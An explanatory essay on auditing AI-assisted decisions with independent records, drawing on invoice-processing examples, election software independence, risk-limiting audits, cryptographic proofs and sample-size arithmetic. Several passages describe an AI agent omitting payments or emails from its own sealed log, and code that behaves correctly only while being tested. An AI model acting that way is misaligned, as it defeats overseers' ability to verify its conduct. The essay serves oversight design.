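# Keeping independent non-AI records so that AI-assisted decisions can be audited

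## What an independent record is and why AI raises the question

An independent record is a record of the facts behind a decision, or of the decision's effects, that the AI system under audit can neither write nor alter. Examples are a bank's statement of a company's account and the paper ballots in an election where software counts the votes. Auditors usually weren't present when a decision was made, so they depend on what other people and systems recorded. When one AI system both helps make the decision and writes the account of it, the auditor has nothing to check that account against. The obvious remedy is a second record from a source other than that system. Such records cost money to make and keep, and they miss things, so an organization has to decide whether one is worth keeping.

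### One invoice, two set-ups

Suppose a company orders 400 cartons of paper at $25 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for $10,000. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US government's audit office, describes how federal agencies traditionally paid such a bill. An official authorised the order, and an employee took the delivery and verified its quantity and quality. Staff then compared the order, the receiving report and the invoice, including stock numbers and unit prices. Finally, a designated official, who could be personally liable for a mistake, authorised the payment. The comparison was a useful check because different people had written the documents, so the supplier's invoice was compared with a receiving report that the supplier had not written.

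If an AI does the office work instead, it reads the invoice, looks up the order and the delivery, approves the bill and instructs the bank to pay. Its log for the day contains this entry: 400 ordered, 400 received, 400 billed, price agrees, $10,000 paid.

In the first set-up, the auditor gets only that log. The entry is detailed and the arithmetic is correct, so the auditor can confirm that the AI's account is internally consistent. But if the AI misread a delivery of 340 cartons as 400, the log shows 400. If the AI paid the same invoice twice and its software dropped the second entry, the log has no record of the second payment for the auditor to question.

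In the second set-up, the auditor also has the bank's statement and the receipt that the storekeeper filled in at the loading dock. The receipt has 340 on it, so the company overpaid by $1,500. The statement lists two transfers of $10,000 to the supplier, but the log has only one. The same auditor finds both errors in a few minutes.

The example goes slightly beyond current products, but its parts exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes software that monitors a mailbox for invoices, extracts their contents, identifies the supplier and drafts the entry in the accounts. People review the drafts, and beside each field that needs review the software displays its own explanation of why it chose the value. As of June 2026 it did not match invoices to purchase orders, so that comparison still had to be made separately. AI agents are also starting to handle payment. Bramwell (2026),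 in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports a trial by BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which agents initiate and complete payments that the buyer has already approved. The concern is that a company might combine these parts. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that one AI able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments would merge duties that companies have spent decades keeping separate.

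Having a person approve an AI's work does not necessarily provide an independent check. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a body sponsored by five US accounting and audit associations, recommends treating AI outputs as claims that need validation. It contrasts two ways of approving an AI's work. In one, the AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the result from the AI's output alone. In the other, the person responsible repeats the matching for every item or for a sample. A person signs off in both cases, but in the first, the manager's signature adds no new information about the underlying transactions.

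### Who writes the record

The writer of a record is the person or system that creates its entries, not whoever stores or reads them. A cloud company that stores an AI's payment log for ten years does not become its writer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) holds that a claim about an AI agent is checkable only if it names the records that would settle it and who writes each one.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as sending email or running code. The invoice AI is one. The software that runs an agent is called a harness. It passes on the agent's tool calls and usually writes its log. When the AI decides to pay, the harness sends the instruction to the bank and adds a line to the file. This file is the system's own log, the record that the AI system, or the software running it, keeps of its own work. Because the harness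 writes the log, a bug in the harness can leave out a payment even if the AI model worked perfectly. For an auditor, neither the model nor the harness is an independent source, and in practice there is seldom a separate record-keeper. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that only the harness wrote the log in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined.

### What a seal protects

Engineers often propose to fix an untrustworthy log by sealing it, which means adding a hash chain, signature or checksum that shows whether a record has changed since it was written. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing one entry breaks its link to all later entries. A digital signature also lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.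 *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from unprotected through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and reports that only two of the approaches it surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

Seals protect a record's integrity, meaning that its entries have not been changed since they were made, but this protection has a gap. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges that an adversary who controls the storage for its own sealed log can alter an entry and recompute every hash that follows, unless someone has lodged the latest hash with an outside party.

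The larger gap is that a seal does not show whether the entries were accurate when written or whether every relevant event was recorded. If the harness wrote "400 received" when 340 cartons arrived and immediately sealed the entry, the seal would still verify. *AuditWeave* assumes that events are recorded honestly when they are captured. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another sealed-log design, lists completeness as a non-goal because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

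No improvement in cryptography will close this second gap. Zhao proves this under a simple model in which the audited system may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and outside writers accurately record whatever passes through them. In the invoice example, the AI might make two payments, each with a valid order behind it. It might instead make the same two payments and a third with no order, and omit the third from its log. The log and its seal would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot properly conclude that every payment had an order.

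A worked case in the same paper resembles the invoice example. An agent's signed and hash-chained log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The mail gateway, which the agent does not control, logged four. Zhao constructed the case for teaching and ran no agent, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. The gateway's entry shows that a fourth email went out from the agent's account, but a person might have been using the same account. The auditor cannot blame the agent until some other record identifies the sender. The same doubt applies to the second $10,000 on the bank statement if a clerk shares the AI's login.

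Accountants have separate names for the two errors in the invoice log. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard from the US regulator of public-company auditors, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (all the transactions that belong in the accounts are there). The auditor of the invoice AI tests occurrence by looking for each payment in the log on the bank statement. To test completeness, the auditor looks for each payment on the statement in the log, which reveals the duplicate payment that the first test would miss.

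### Keeping the record out of the AI's hands

A record can start out independent but stop being so before it reaches the auditor. For example, a bank writes its own statement, but if an AI agent downloads the file, converts it and puts it in the audit folder, the agent could have altered what the auditor reads. This breaks the chain of custody, which is the documented control of a record from its creation to the audit.

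The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company only. It also treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly, for instance by writing to the bank, as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. When a company provides electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must find out how the company received and processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company modified the information or the controls that would have prevented this. This testing requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the regulator's announcement (PCAOB, 2025). The rule is not specific to AI, but it is relevant to an AI agent with write access to the audit folder, because the agent could modify the evidence there.

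### Non-AI does not mean non-digital

Whether a record is independent depends on who can write or alter its entries, not on whether it is on paper. A mail server's delivery log is digital, but it is independent if every message must pass through the server and the AI has no permission to change the log. A printout of the AI's summary of the week's payments is not independent, because the AI wrote the summary.

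| Record | Medium | Writer | Independent of the invoice AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment log | Digital | The harness | No |
| Printed summary of the week's payments | Paper | The AI | No |
| Receipt from the loading dock | Paper | The storekeeper | Yes |
| The same receipt, retyped into the stock system by the AI | Digital | The AI | No |
| Statement that the bank sends to the auditor | Digital | The bank | Yes |
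| Mail server's delivery log | Digital | The mail server | Yes, if the AI cannot alter it |

Paper and digital files fail in different ways. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* (2011), prepared by a group advising on US voting-machine guidelines, says that electronic records are easier both to preserve and to lose than paper ones. Some voting machines printed their paper trail on thermal paper, which degrades quickly under heat or light. The group thought that keeping both kinds of record offered some protection.

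Requiring two people to handle a transaction works well against human error and fraud, but NIST warns that two separately developed programs may share components and so fail together. This complicates any plan to have a second AI check the first. If the second AI reads the same blurred scan of the dock receipt through the same text-recognition software, it may well arrive at 400 too. NIST concedes that what counts as sufficient independence is debatable and depends on the records and their use. That seems right, and it applies to people as well. The supplier's invoice is independent of the AI, but the supplier gains from overstating the quantity, so the storekeeper's receipt is better evidence of how much arrived.

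### Inputs, actions and results

Records also differ in what they cover. The order, the agreed price and the dock receipt are inputs to the decision, and the bank transfer is the action. The result is what happens afterwards, such as the supplier refunding a duplicate payment or sending a reminder for a bill that the log lists as paid. A record of one is a poor substitute for a record of another, since a bank statement shows that $10,000 left the account but has no information about the cartons.

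Result records can expose an error nobody thought to look for, but they tend to arrive late. COSO describes an AI process that booked expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process did not detect the change and stopped recording the monthly cost. The accounting team found the omission only when it examined variances at the end of the month, and had to make an adjustment the month after.

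An auditor can check whether the AI recorded its work correctly by comparing its log with an independent record of the same events. Checking whether it decided correctly is harder, because accurate records may not include everything the auditor needs. Suppose all the records agree that the company ordered, received and paid for 400 cartons, but its contract gave a 10% discount at that volume. The AI overpaid by $1,000, even though every entry is accurate. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the same point about a log that records only what an agent did, when, and whether it had permission. An auditor can't tell from such a log whether a person was able to intervene, because that depends on who had the authority to stop the agent and how much time they had.

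NIST treats detecting an error, diagnosing its cause and correcting it as steps of increasing difficulty. The mismatch between 340 and 400 reveals an error at once. To diagnose it, the auditor probably needs the scan that the AI read. To correct it, somebody must know how many cartons arrived, and the office may have used them up by the time of the audit. Errors in voting are even harder to correct, because only the voter knows which vote was intended. Once the voters have gone home, election officials cannot detect or correct a vote that the machine recorded consistently but wrongly. The independent record of an input therefore has to exist before anyone suspects a problem.

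Mathematics can partly answer how well such records work. Proofs establish what a record can and cannot show under stated assumptions about who controls it, and sampling theory gives the number of records an auditor must check to have a given chance of finding an error. Experiments with planted errors measure how many a comparison with the record catches, but only for the systems and tasks tested. Elections, accounting and medicine provide experience from real institutions, where records get lost and checkers are sometimes inattentive. Much of that experience comes from settings without AI agents, so applying it to AI requires an argument that it carries over. Cost estimates help determine whether the protection is worth buying, but they are only as good as the guesses about how often errors occur and how much harm they do.

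## What a record can prove: software independence and its formal successors

Much of the theory of independent records comes from elections. A paperless voting machine has the same weakness as the invoice AI, because one piece of software takes the votes, stores them and reports the total. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a test for such machines in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. They call a voting system software-independent if “an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an ...”.

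"Undetected" means that nobody has noticed the fault, and "undetectable" means that nobody could notice its effect. A system can therefore meet the definition despite faulty software, and even a wrong count, as long as an available check could expose the error. Rivest and Wack took this approach because they thought it practically impossible to find every fault in a large program.

The published version of the paper, *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008), adds a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace all the voting software. If the adversary could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. The adversary also represents ordinary bugs that testing missed. Finding the fault by reading the code does not count as detection, because Rivest considers code too hard to evaluate.

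### Three ways to vote

A paperless touchscreen machine is not software-independent. The voter touches a name, the machine adds one to a number in its memory, and at the end of the day it prints the totals. Replacement software could add the vote to another candidate's number, and officials would have nothing to compare the total with. They can test some machines with mock votes during the election, but this doesn't verify the result. Rivest and Wack cite a machine that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. In that election, 4,400 votes were lost and officials had to re-run part of it. Rivest and Wack doubt that mock voting would have revealed the limit. Rivest adds that malicious code might receive a signal that a test is under way and count votes correctly until it ends.

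A voting system in which voters mark paper ballots by hand and feed them into a scanner is software-independent. If the scanner's software reported a false total, a hand count of the ballots would expose it. The system qualifies even if nobody does the hand count, because Rivest treats software independence as depending on what the equipment makes possible. Other equipment in the same election may not qualify. If an electronic poll book keeps the only list of who voted, nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters. The ballots are then good evidence of the votes marked on them, but there is no independent evidence that the set of ballots is complete.

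Encrypted voting is the hardest of the three to classify. Rivest and Virza's *Software Independence Revisited* (2016) describes systems that encrypt each vote and post it on a public list. Voters can check that their encrypted votes are on the list, and officials publish a mathematical proof that the total follows from it. But voters can't read the encryption, so the software could have encrypted a vote for someone else. In some designs, ballots come printed with both the readable choices and their encrypted forms. Voters and auditors pick some of these ballots at random, withdraw them from use, and make the system show that the two forms match. Rivest and Virza consider this kind of check essential, and without it the design is software-dependent.

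Such checks are probabilistic. Rivest and Wack note that in many schemes a voter catches a misrepresented vote with a probability of at least one half. If the software alters ten votes and all ten voters check, the chance that none of them catches the change is less than one in a thousand. Some systems, however, were open to an attack in which voters who had made the same choice received identical receipts. These voters all found the same vote on the list and took it for their own, so the attacker could add false votes in place of the missing ones.

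Encrypted voting can pass the test for software independence even though the voting software writes the record, because a person who knows the true vote can challenge the software at an unpredictable moment. Software independence is therefore slightly broader than keeping an independent record, and the case for cryptography discussed below depends on this difference.

Detecting a wrong result helps little if the only remedy is another election. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without re-running the vote. Whether a paper trail qualifies can depend on its legal status. If the paper is legally the ballot, officials can recount it, but if it serves only to reveal errors, they have to hold another election. If the votes are encrypted, officials can correct the result only if they still have the decryption keys. In the invoice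 example, the dock receipt offers this stronger protection because it shows that 400 is wrong and supplies the right number. A broken seal on the AI's log would show only that someone had changed an entry.

### What the short definition leaves out

US voting-system guidelines adopted a version of the principle in 2021 and extended it to hardware faults. In *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023), Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues tried to state the definition mathematically and found it incomplete.

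Software independence covers only faults in the software and assumes that everyone else behaves properly. Jamroga and colleagues give the example of an official who counts the paper ballots alone, compares the count with the scanner's total, and announces the result if the two agree. This system is software-independent because an honest official would catch any false total, but a dishonest one could announce any result without voters being able to tell. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that the definition says nobody should have to trust the software, but not what people should trust instead. Rivest and Wack add that a system can be software-independent for most voters but not for a blind voter, who may need software to read the printed ballot aloud. An auditor who has an AI summarise the dock receipts similarly depends on software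 to read the record.

The definition also depends on which checks are available. A system may pass if auditors can afford an expensive forensic examination, and fail if they can't or if the law forbids it. Jamroga and colleagues therefore define software independence relative to a set of audits that are legal and practical. Even then, an audit may be very unlikely to detect a change. They describe an election in which officials publish a scan of every ballot, and auditors recount the scans and compare one randomly chosen scan with its paper original. Suppose the true result is 51% to 49%. Software that switches slightly more than 1% of the scans reverses it, and the auditors have only about a 1% chance of picking a switched one. The system still satisfies the original wording, because detection is possible.

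Nor does the original wording penalise false alarms. Read literally, it allows a system that rejects every result, since no error would ever escape it. Jamroga and colleagues fix this with two numbers:

- ε (epsilon) is the largest chance that the audit rejects a correct outcome.
- δ (delta) is the largest chance that the audit accepts a wrong outcome.

Both are worst cases over everything an attacker might do to the software. The attacker may know the audit plan in advance, but not which ballots the auditors will draw.

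A system that always raises the alarm has ε = 1 and δ = 0. An official who ignores the evidence and rejects results at random with probability p has ε = p and δ = 1 − p. Both sums are 1, so an audit has to bring the sum below 1 to be better than guessing. A full hand count of secure ballots makes both numbers zero. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn records and limits the chance of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected. The maximum chance allowed is called the risk limit. With a risk limit of 5%, ε is 0 and δ is 0.05. This standard seems more useful than the original yes-or-no definition. It isn't specific to elections, but it requires someone to be able to say what a correct outcome is.

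### Custody before counting

The zeros above depend on the ballots being secure. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) argue that officials should produce positive evidence that the reported outcome reflects how people voted. They propose combining software-independent equipment with a risk-limiting audit and a compliance audit, which checks whether the ballots are complete and untouched.

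The compliance audit has to come before the risk-limiting audit. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, explain that a risk-limiting audit corrects a wrong result by replacing it with the result of a full hand count. If someone has added false ballots to the boxes, even a careful hand count may replace a correct result with a wrong one.

Much of a compliance audit is bookkeeping. Officials check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the number cast, spoiled and left blank, and that the ballots returned do not outnumber the signatures in the poll book. They have to count the physical ballots rather than use the voting system's figure, because staff sometimes scan a box twice or forget to scan one, and the system's figure would include the same error. Officials also compare the numbers on the seals with those staff wrote down when applying them, and review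 custody logs and surveillance video.

The same order makes sense for the invoice AI. Before comparing dock receipts with the log, the auditor should check whether all the receipts are there and whether the AI could have changed any.

Appel and Stark also think software independence is too weak, because a system can meet the definition regardless of who detects an error or whether they can prove it. Some voting machines print a paper ballot from the voter's touchscreen choices. If hacked software changes 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of voters check their printouts carefully, about one voter in 285 will complain. Officials cannot tell whether these voters are right, mistaken or lying, and are very unlikely to cancel an election on their word. The system is software-independent because the error is detectable, but in practice the error goes uncorrected.

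Together with Richard DeMillo, they therefore proposed two further requirements. A system is contestable if it can produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software fault has changed that outcome. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct, whatever faults occurred. Hand-marked ballots with good custody meet both requirements, while machine-printed ballots meet neither.

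These requirements carry over well to AI. A patient who insists that an AI-written note leaves out a symptom is in the same position as the voter with the wrong printout. If the consultation was recorded, the patient could prove the omission, or the doctor could prove that the note is accurate. Without a recording, a third party has only the AI's note and the memories of the patient and the doctor.

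### What counts as an error in a decision

Jamroga and colleagues use "software" loosely for whatever part of a system people do not want to rely on. If that part is an AI and its harness, an undetected error in either must not be able to cause an undetectable error in the AI-assisted decision. The invoice example meets this requirement if the company keeps the order, the dock receipt and the bank statement out of the AI's reach. The right payment is the quantity received times the agreed price, and those records contain both.

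In an election, the correct outcome is by definition what the counting rule yields when officials apply it to the ballots, so the ballots themselves record the facts that determine it. Many other decisions lack such a record. A diagnosis is also about a fact, but usually no document contains that fact when the doctor decides. A later test may settle the matter, or the patient may recover without anyone finding out. A credit decision is even harder to check, because a lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender also chooses whether a 10% risk of default is acceptable, and no record could prove that choice correct.

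The theory of elections has a small version of this problem. When candidates tie and the software picks the winner, either result is correct. Jamroga and colleagues observe that nobody can tell from a single election whether the software gave both candidates a chance. Similarly, records of one borderline loan application might show that a refusal was permissible. But an AI that refused every borderline applicant from one district could pass that check each time, and an auditor would notice the pattern only by comparing many cases.

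Rivest sets aside software that influences voters, for example by displaying one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others, because no correct outcome exists until the voter has chosen. This is reasonable for a theory of counting votes, but it excludes a great deal in AI-assisted decisions, where the AI's whole purpose is often to influence the person who decides. If a doctor reads an AI's summary and then signs a diagnosis, the signature is an excellent record of the doctor's decision but does not show what the summary left out.

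So the definition fits parts of such a decision better than the whole. An auditor can use independent records to settle whether the AI had the patient's words or the applicant's income right, and whether the hospital or the lender then took the recorded action. But those records can't settle whether the judgment in between was good, unless a later result reveals it.

### Three verdicts on an AI agent

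Zhao's work on AI agents tests narrower claims than whether an agent's judgment is good. Zhao requires anyone who makes a claim about an agent to fix four things before looking at any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with policy P-7 is specific enough, while "our agent is safe" is not. The verdict is that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

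The proofs rest on comparing two possible histories of March that would leave the auditor with exactly the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. Answering either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the histories, so "undecidable" is the only answer that is never wrong.

Refuting a claim that an agent followed a policy is comparatively easy. Suppose the policy requires prior permission for every email. If the records establish that the agent sent a certain email, and a complete log of permissions has none for it, then the claim is false in every history that fits those records. The auditor can reach this conclusion even if other records are missing.

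Supporting a claim takes much more, because of omissions like the unlogged third payment in the invoice example. Suppose the agent could have sent one more forbidden email without changing any record outside its control. Then every history in which the claim is true has a twin in which the agent sent that email and did not log it, so the records cannot support the claim. Sealing the log does not help, even if the agent's operator gives the latest hash to an outside party. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues that tested this weakness. Likewise, if only the agent's own interface recorded that a person approved an email, there is a twin history in which nobody approved it.

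Zhao's worked case, in which an agent's log has three emails and the mail gateway has four, is less straightforward than it first appears. Policy P-7 requires a grant for each email, meaning a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person has to approve the grant beforehand, and an authorization server outside the agent's control records it. Zhao discusses three emails that the agent logged and one that it did not:

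| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later to the same recipient with the same attachment | Complies |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | Violates the policy |
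| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

The claim is refuted by tx-23, which the agent had logged. The auditor can't tell whether the fourth email also refutes it, because the account is shared. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each message, and that record had identified the agent as the sender of the fourth email, that email would refute the claim too, provided the log of grants was complete. Recording the program is an easy improvement, but an organization has to make it before the audit. Even without tx-23, the claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

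Zhao's results assume that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Dropping this assumption would not make any unsupported claim supportable, since an agent that can also invent entries only adds to the histories that an auditor has to rule out. The results depend more on the assumption that outside writers are accurate. If the authorization server had failed to record the grant for tx-23, the auditor would wrongly accuse the agent. The log of grants must therefore be complete, a condition that plays the same role here as the compliance audit does in an election. Zhao also presents the conditions for support as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway log is of little use if the agent can send email by another route.

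### Can cryptography replace the second record?

A serious objection to keeping second records is that they are a clumsy way to check a computation. They cost money, people lose them, and auditors usually examine only a sample. If software could prove mathematically that it had followed the rules in every case, an organization might not need them.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) shows how this could work with two main tools. The first is a cryptographic commitment, in which an organization publishes a short string computed from a file. The string reveals nothing about the file, but the organization cannot later produce a different file that matches it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about hidden data without revealing the data. The organization commits to its decision rule, the inputs in a case and the outcome, then proves that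 the rule gives that outcome for those inputs.

Their example is the US lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and in the 2012 lottery programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Publishing everything would not have solved the problem, because the applicants' names are private and the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. Under the proposed design, the department would commit to its software well before the lottery and to the list of applicants before the draw. Part of the random starting number would come from a public ceremony or from outside organizations. Anyone could then verify that the department had produced the announced winners by running that software on that list.

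This is better than a second record in some respects. It covers every decision and keeps private data private. It also establishes that the rule existed before anyone knew whom it would favour, which a bank statement or a dock receipt cannot do. Rivest and Virza stress that with a zero-knowledge proof of the result, an observer does not need to trust the hardware. Otherwise, even if engineers prove a program correct, it is extremely hard to establish that the hardware is running that program and nothing else. The most efficient systems they surveyed produced proofs of a few hundred bytes that took a few milliseconds to check, although a careless or malicious initial set-up could make those proofs worthless.

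Similar methods are being developed for AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account gets the lowest grade, and logs that its provider controls get the next. Logs whose hashes an outside witness holds rank above these. The top grade goes to records from attested execution, in which protected hardware certifies what code ran. They expect proofs that a particular model produced a particular output to earn the top grade too as the technique matures. Such evidence could show, for instance, whether a vendor had quietly substituted a cheaper model.

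The proofs start from the committed inputs, however, and the invoice AI got its input wrong. Suppose its rule is to pay $25 for each carton received. It misreads the receipt and commits to 400 cartons as the input and $10,000 as the outcome. The proof is valid, because 400 times $25 is $10,000, but the company has overpaid by $1,500. Kroll and colleagues are also clear that a proof of this kind does not make the rule lawful or wise. If the contract included a discount that the rule ignored, the proof would still be valid even though the price was wrong.

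It is also hard to prove that a record is complete. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is harder to prove that the applicants in the lottery are the people who applied. The operator could add invented entries and give any places they win to favoured people. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because the reading might have been partial. For 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. A hash of such a file is correct, and protected hardware could attest to it, but it covers only the beginning of the contents. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend attaching a statement of scope to every important record: whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was left out and why.

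For the lottery, Kroll and colleagues point to methods from verifiable voting, which rely on people outside the system to check their own entries. Similarly, for the invoice AI, the storekeeper could sign the count of cartons at the dock, and the AI's proof would have to start from the signed number. The bank could refuse any payment without a valid proof, so that no payment could go unlogged. This would be a strong design, probably stronger than a filing cabinet of receipts. But it works only because the storekeeper and the bank are outside the AI's control, and the signed count is an independent record in digital form. Cryptography can greatly reduce how much an auditor has to take on trust between the loading dock and the bank, but someone other than the AI still has to count the cartons.

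## How much random checking achieves: sample size, shared errors and deterrence

Once the storekeeper has counted the cartons, someone has to compare the count with the AI's entry. A small company can do this for every delivery. A hospital network whose AI drafts 100,000 consultation notes a year can't have staff listen to every recording, so its auditors have to rely on a random sample. Election researchers have worked out much of the mathematics of how large the sample must be.

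### A risk-limiting audit step by step

The risk limit caps the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) uses "outcome" to mean who won, so a total that is off by 40 votes doesn't make the outcome wrong if the same candidate won. A 5% risk limit means that if the scanners named the wrong winner, the audit would fail to correct this at most 5% of the time, not that 5% of audited results are wrong.

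Suppose a scanner counts 10,000 paper ballots and reports 5,500 votes for Alice and 4,500 for Bob, a margin of 10 percentage points. Officials have already confirmed that the ballots are complete and untouched. The audit then goes as follows:

1. Officials choose the risk limit, here 5%, and list the ballots. The list, known as a ballot manifest, gives the number of ballots in each box, so that "ballot 4,717" refers to one particular sheet of paper.
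2. They generate a random number, the seed, in public, for example by rolling dice. They do this only after the list and the scanner's results are final, because a cheat who knew the seed earlier could keep misread ballots out of the draw.
3. A published program turns the seed into a series of ballot numbers. Any observer can run the program and get the same numbers.
4. Auditors fetch those ballots, read them by eye and calculate how strongly they support the reported winner.
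5. If the support is strong enough for the risk limit, the audit stops and the result stands. If not, the auditors draw more ballots.
6. If the evidence stays weak, they end up reading every ballot, and the hand count replaces the scanner's result.

Auditors should also read the original ballot rather than a copy. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, notes that staff often copy mailed ballots by hand before scanning, because creases from folding can confuse the scanner. A copying mistake would appear both on the copy and in the scanner's reading of it, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

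### One contest, two methods

The number of ballots the auditors need to check depends on what they do with each one. In a ballot-polling audit, they look only at the paper ballots in a random sample. One standard test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot for Alice multiplies the score by 1.1 (her reported share of 55% divided by 50%), and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.9 (his 45% divided by 50%). The auditors confirm Alice's win if the score reaches 20.

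The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% risk limit. If Alice did not win, at best she tied. In a tie, the multipliers 1.1 and 0.9 are equally likely and average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditors therefore confirm a false win at most 5% of the time, however long they keep drawing.

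If the scanner was right, the score tends to grow. Its logarithm rises on average by 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.0050, per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 3.0 / 0.0050 = 600 ballots.

In a comparison audit, the auditors compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's reading of it. Alice's reported margin is 1,000 votes, so if she did not win, the scanner's errors must have added at least 1,000 votes to it. One misread ballot can add at most two, by turning a vote for Bob into a vote for Alice. So at least 500 of the 10,000 readings, or 5%, must be wrong. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) gives the general rule that when the declared winner is wrong, the share of mismatched records is at least half the margin, measured as a share of all ballots.

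If 5% of the readings are wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn ballots all match their readings is about 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 ballots and 4.8% for 59. So 59 ballots, about a tenth of the polling sample, are enough to confirm Alice's win if they all match.

As a check, Stark calculates that in a contest with a 5-point margin and the same risk limit, polling takes about 2,300 ballots on average and comparison about 125. The polling sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin, and the comparison sample to the margin itself. Doubling the margin to 10 points should therefore reduce the polling sample to 575 ballots and the comparison sample to about 63. The gap is wider in close contests. At a 1-point margin, polling typically takes more than 50,000 ballots, according to Fuller and colleagues, while the formula for a clean comparison gives 598.

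The number of voters hardly matters, because both calculations depend on percentages. Stark estimates that checking about 70 ballots from across California could confirm a presidential result there if the reported results were accurate.

The comparison audit takes less work because it uses the scanner's readings, even though nobody trusts them. Auditors can check each reading against one sheet of paper. An AI's log usually has an entry for each decision, so auditors can check those entries against the independent record in the same way. The log is therefore worth keeping alongside that record even if it is untrustworthy.

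Real comparisons rarely come out clean, because some voters leave ambiguous marks and staff sometimes fetch the wrong ballot. Fuller and colleagues calculate that with a 1-point margin and low rates of such errors, one common test needs 1,220 ballots for a 95% chance of finishing, about twice the 598 needed when the sample is clean. A stricter risk limit adds relatively little work. With Alice's 10-point margin, 45 clean comparisons are enough for the 10% limit that Virginia uses, 69 for Colorado's 3%, and 90 for a limit of 1%.

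### Decisions without a margin

The hospital's 100,000 notes have no winning margin from which to calculate how many errors would be too many, so someone has to choose a tolerable error rate. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the notes omit or misstate a symptom the patient mentioned on the recording. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors need the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.99 gives 298.1, so they need 299 checks, all without errors.

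A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the auditors need about 3,000 clean checks. For very low rates, the sample becomes so large that it uses up much of the pile, which reduces the number slightly:

| Error rate to rule out | Faulty notes at that rate | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |
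| 0.01% | 10 | About 26,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95,000 |

Even if auditors find no errors in a sample of 299 notes, nearly 1,000 faulty notes could remain. An AI with an error rate of 0.5% meets the hospital's standard, but 299 checks would still find at least one error 78% of the time. Auditors who want to allow for one error must plan for 473 checks from the start, because adding checks only after a bad result would raise the chance of passing an AI that is too inaccurate. The result also applies only to the period and software that the auditors sampled. If the vendor changes the model every month and the hospital wants the same assurance about each version, it needs 299 checks a month, or 3,588 a year.

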